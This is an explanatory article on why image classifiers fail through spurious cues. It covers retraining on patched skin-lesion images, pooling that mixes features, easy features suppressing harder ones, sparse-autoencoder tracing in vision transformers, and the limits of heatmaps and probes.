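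After retraining, the network was more accurate on lesions with a patch than on those without. It recognised 98.6% of malignant lesions with a patch and 85.8% without one. For benign lesions, the figures were 95.8% and 77.7%. A network that ignored patches would probably show smaller differences. The team had added the patches on malignant lesions with software, whereas those on benign lesions were real, so the new layer may have learned to tell real patches from pasted ones.

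Useful information can also disappear before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) trained a new classifier on selected features from every layer, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard datasets. If a probe fails on the last layer's features, that therefore shows only that the information is hard to extract there.

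### Features that pooling mixes together

Chew and Wang looked for features that become mixed during averaging. They used pictures with a handwritten digit next to a small photograph, where the photograph determined the class and the digit usually matched it. They replaced one half at a time with the same half of another picture and measured how much the network's output changed. If $E_{\text{photo}}$ and $E_{\text{digit}}$ are the two changes, the photograph's share of the influence is the average of

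$$\frac{E_{\text{photo}}}{E_{\text{photo}}+E_{\text{digit}}}$$

In the normally trained network, many features responded about equally to both halves when measured over the whole picture, but at single positions the same features often responded almost entirely to one half. Ordinary pooling averages the positions and so combines the two signals.

The team replaced the plain average with a weighted one. If $f_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ at position $i$, the pooled value is

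$$h_j=\sum_i a_{ij}f_{ij}$$

Plain averaging over 49 positions sets every $a_{ij}$ to 1/49. In the new version, a small added module calculates the weights from the picture itself. The table shows how much of the influence on the final answer came from the photograph:

| Training | Photograph's share |
|---|---|
| Standard, digits unrelated to the class | 95.6% |
| Standard, digits usually matching the class | 69.9% |
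| Last layer retrained | 81.6% |
| Last layer and last convolutional layer retrained | 85.7% |
| Last layer and new pooling module trained | 95.2% |

The extra trainable weights don't explain the new pooling's advantage, because retraining the last convolutional layer involved more of them and achieved less. This is good evidence that pooling caused much of the remaining reliance on digits. The gain in accuracy was smaller, at 1.2 to 4.0 points over retraining the last layer alone, measured across six datasets on pictures that broke the usual pattern. The new pooling made little difference when the spurious cue was the colour of a digit, which occupies the same positions as the digit's shape. Better pooling may therefore help with a lynx on a bridge, but probably not with an animal whose own fur is misleading.

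Vision transformers also lose information about objects at this stage. When Bersch and colleagues tested five of them on objects with swapped backgrounds, "found but lost" errors made up 11% to 33% of errors, depending on the model. The team called the other errors "no detection", which probably overstates the failure, because these errors often still showed some trace of the object. In ViT-B/16, the right class had a median rank of ninth out of 1,000 in these errors, though the background itself may have raised its rank in some pictures.

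### When an easy feature suppresses a harder one

A network may fail to learn a useful feature because it has learned an easier one. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained small networks on lists of 32 ones and zeros. Half of each list contained an easy cue, which a single layer can extract. The other half contained a hard cue, which depended on a combination of digits and predicted the correct label 90% of the time.

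When the easy cue was right 80% of the time, the networks relied on it more than on the better, harder cue. Probes could recover the hard cue reliably only from networks that used it, and more flexible probes did little better. Yet a probe could recover single digits of the input with about 80% accuracy. The networks had kept much of the raw information but hadn't combined it into the hard cue.

This is a clear case of a missing feature, but the network had only five layers and was trained on 256 examples that weren't pictures. In experiments with AlexNet and ResNet-50 on simple coloured shapes, the less favoured feature was only partly suppressed. Probes recovered colour much better than shape when each predicted the class perfectly, and shape better than texture when those two did. The less favoured feature was sometimes harder to recover than before training, though often still partly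 recoverable.

The order of preference matched how easily probes could recover each feature from an untrained network. Shape ranked ahead of texture, the reverse of the usual result for ImageNet networks, so which feature is easier to recover depends on the images.

### Tracing errors to features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to trace an answer back through a network. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that rewrite a layer's activations $\mathbf{x}$ as a combination of a few more specific features:

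$$\mathbf{x}\approx W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is a long list with only a few nonzero entries. People name each entry by looking at the image patches that activate it most.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies this to every layer of a vision transformer and estimates which features in one layer drive those in the next. Its best example is ImageNet's "freight car" class, whose training pictures often show graffiti. The method traced the network's freight car feature to earlier features for graffiti, containers and wheels.

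The researchers then switched off one spurious feature in each of seven classes with known biases. Neuhaus and colleagues' test uses photographs that show only the spurious cue, such as graffiti without a freight car. The separation score on this test rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed (from 84.9% to 84.8%). Because the researchers changed only these features, the higher score shows that the features contributed to the bias.

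That still doesn't explain any particular error. An average over photographs doesn't show which wrong answers changed, and the researchers chose classes whose biases earlier work had already found. To explain why a network classified one lynx as a park bench, they would need to switch off a suspected plank feature and see whether the answer changed. They would also need to switch off other, equally active features, since almost any disturbance could change a close decision.

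Tracing an error to training pictures requires a different experiment. Feldman and Zhang used influence scores to find training pictures that help a network classify a test picture correctly. A strongly negative score would point to a picture that makes an error more likely, such as one of a bench on similar planks. As with features, a training picture that looks like the misclassified one might have had no effect on the answer.

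### The limits of heatmaps

Researchers often use heatmaps, also called saliency maps, to argue that a network used the wrong cue. For a network that averages its features, a common kind of heatmap shows the contribution of each position to the score of class $y$:

$$\frac{1}{49}\,\mathbf{w}_y\cdot\mathbf{f}_i$$

A map for "park bench" could be blank over the lynx even if the network had detected the animal, because lynx features needn't affect the park bench score. A map for "lynx" might be bright in the same place. Comparing the two maps would help show whether the network had detected the lynx, but many published examples include only the map for the network's answer.

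Heatmaps also don't identify which feature of a highlighted area the classifier used. A bright area on a bridge could reflect the planks' texture, their straight edges or their colour. The location is also uncertain, because the features at one position are computed from a larger part of the picture. Le and colleagues warn that their maps of lesions and patches may be inaccurate.

Methods that use gradients, which estimate how the network's answer would respond to small changes, add another source of error because gradients in vision transformers are noisy. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, correcting the gradients raised the share of the class score that the selected features could reproduce by themselves from 74.2% to 94.1%, averaged over selections of different sizes. A convincing map can therefore suggest which part of a photograph to edit, but the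 evidence about cause comes from testing whether the edit changes the answer.

### What failures and successful probes prove

A classifier that mislabels an image may still have learned the relevant concept. The Waterbirds network with 38.4% accuracy on its worst group had learned to recognise the birds, and many objects from ImageNet-A could be recognised without new features once they were cropped. Sometimes, though, the network did fail because it hadn't learned the concept, as with the small networks that never extracted the harder cue.

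A successful probe also doesn't prove that the network learned the concept. Hermann and Lampinen tested probes on an AlexNet with random weights, using pictures of large letters made of small ones. The probes identified both the large and the small letters more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% expected from guessing. The network was untrained, so this accuracy came from the pictures, the network's structure and the probes' own training. A probe's success on a trained network is evidence that the network learned the concept only if the probe does clearly better than the same probe on an untrained network.

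Even when a probe can read a feature from a network's activations, the network may not use that information in its answers. A probe that works on most photographs of lynxes is also weak evidence about any particular one, because the feature may be inactive there.
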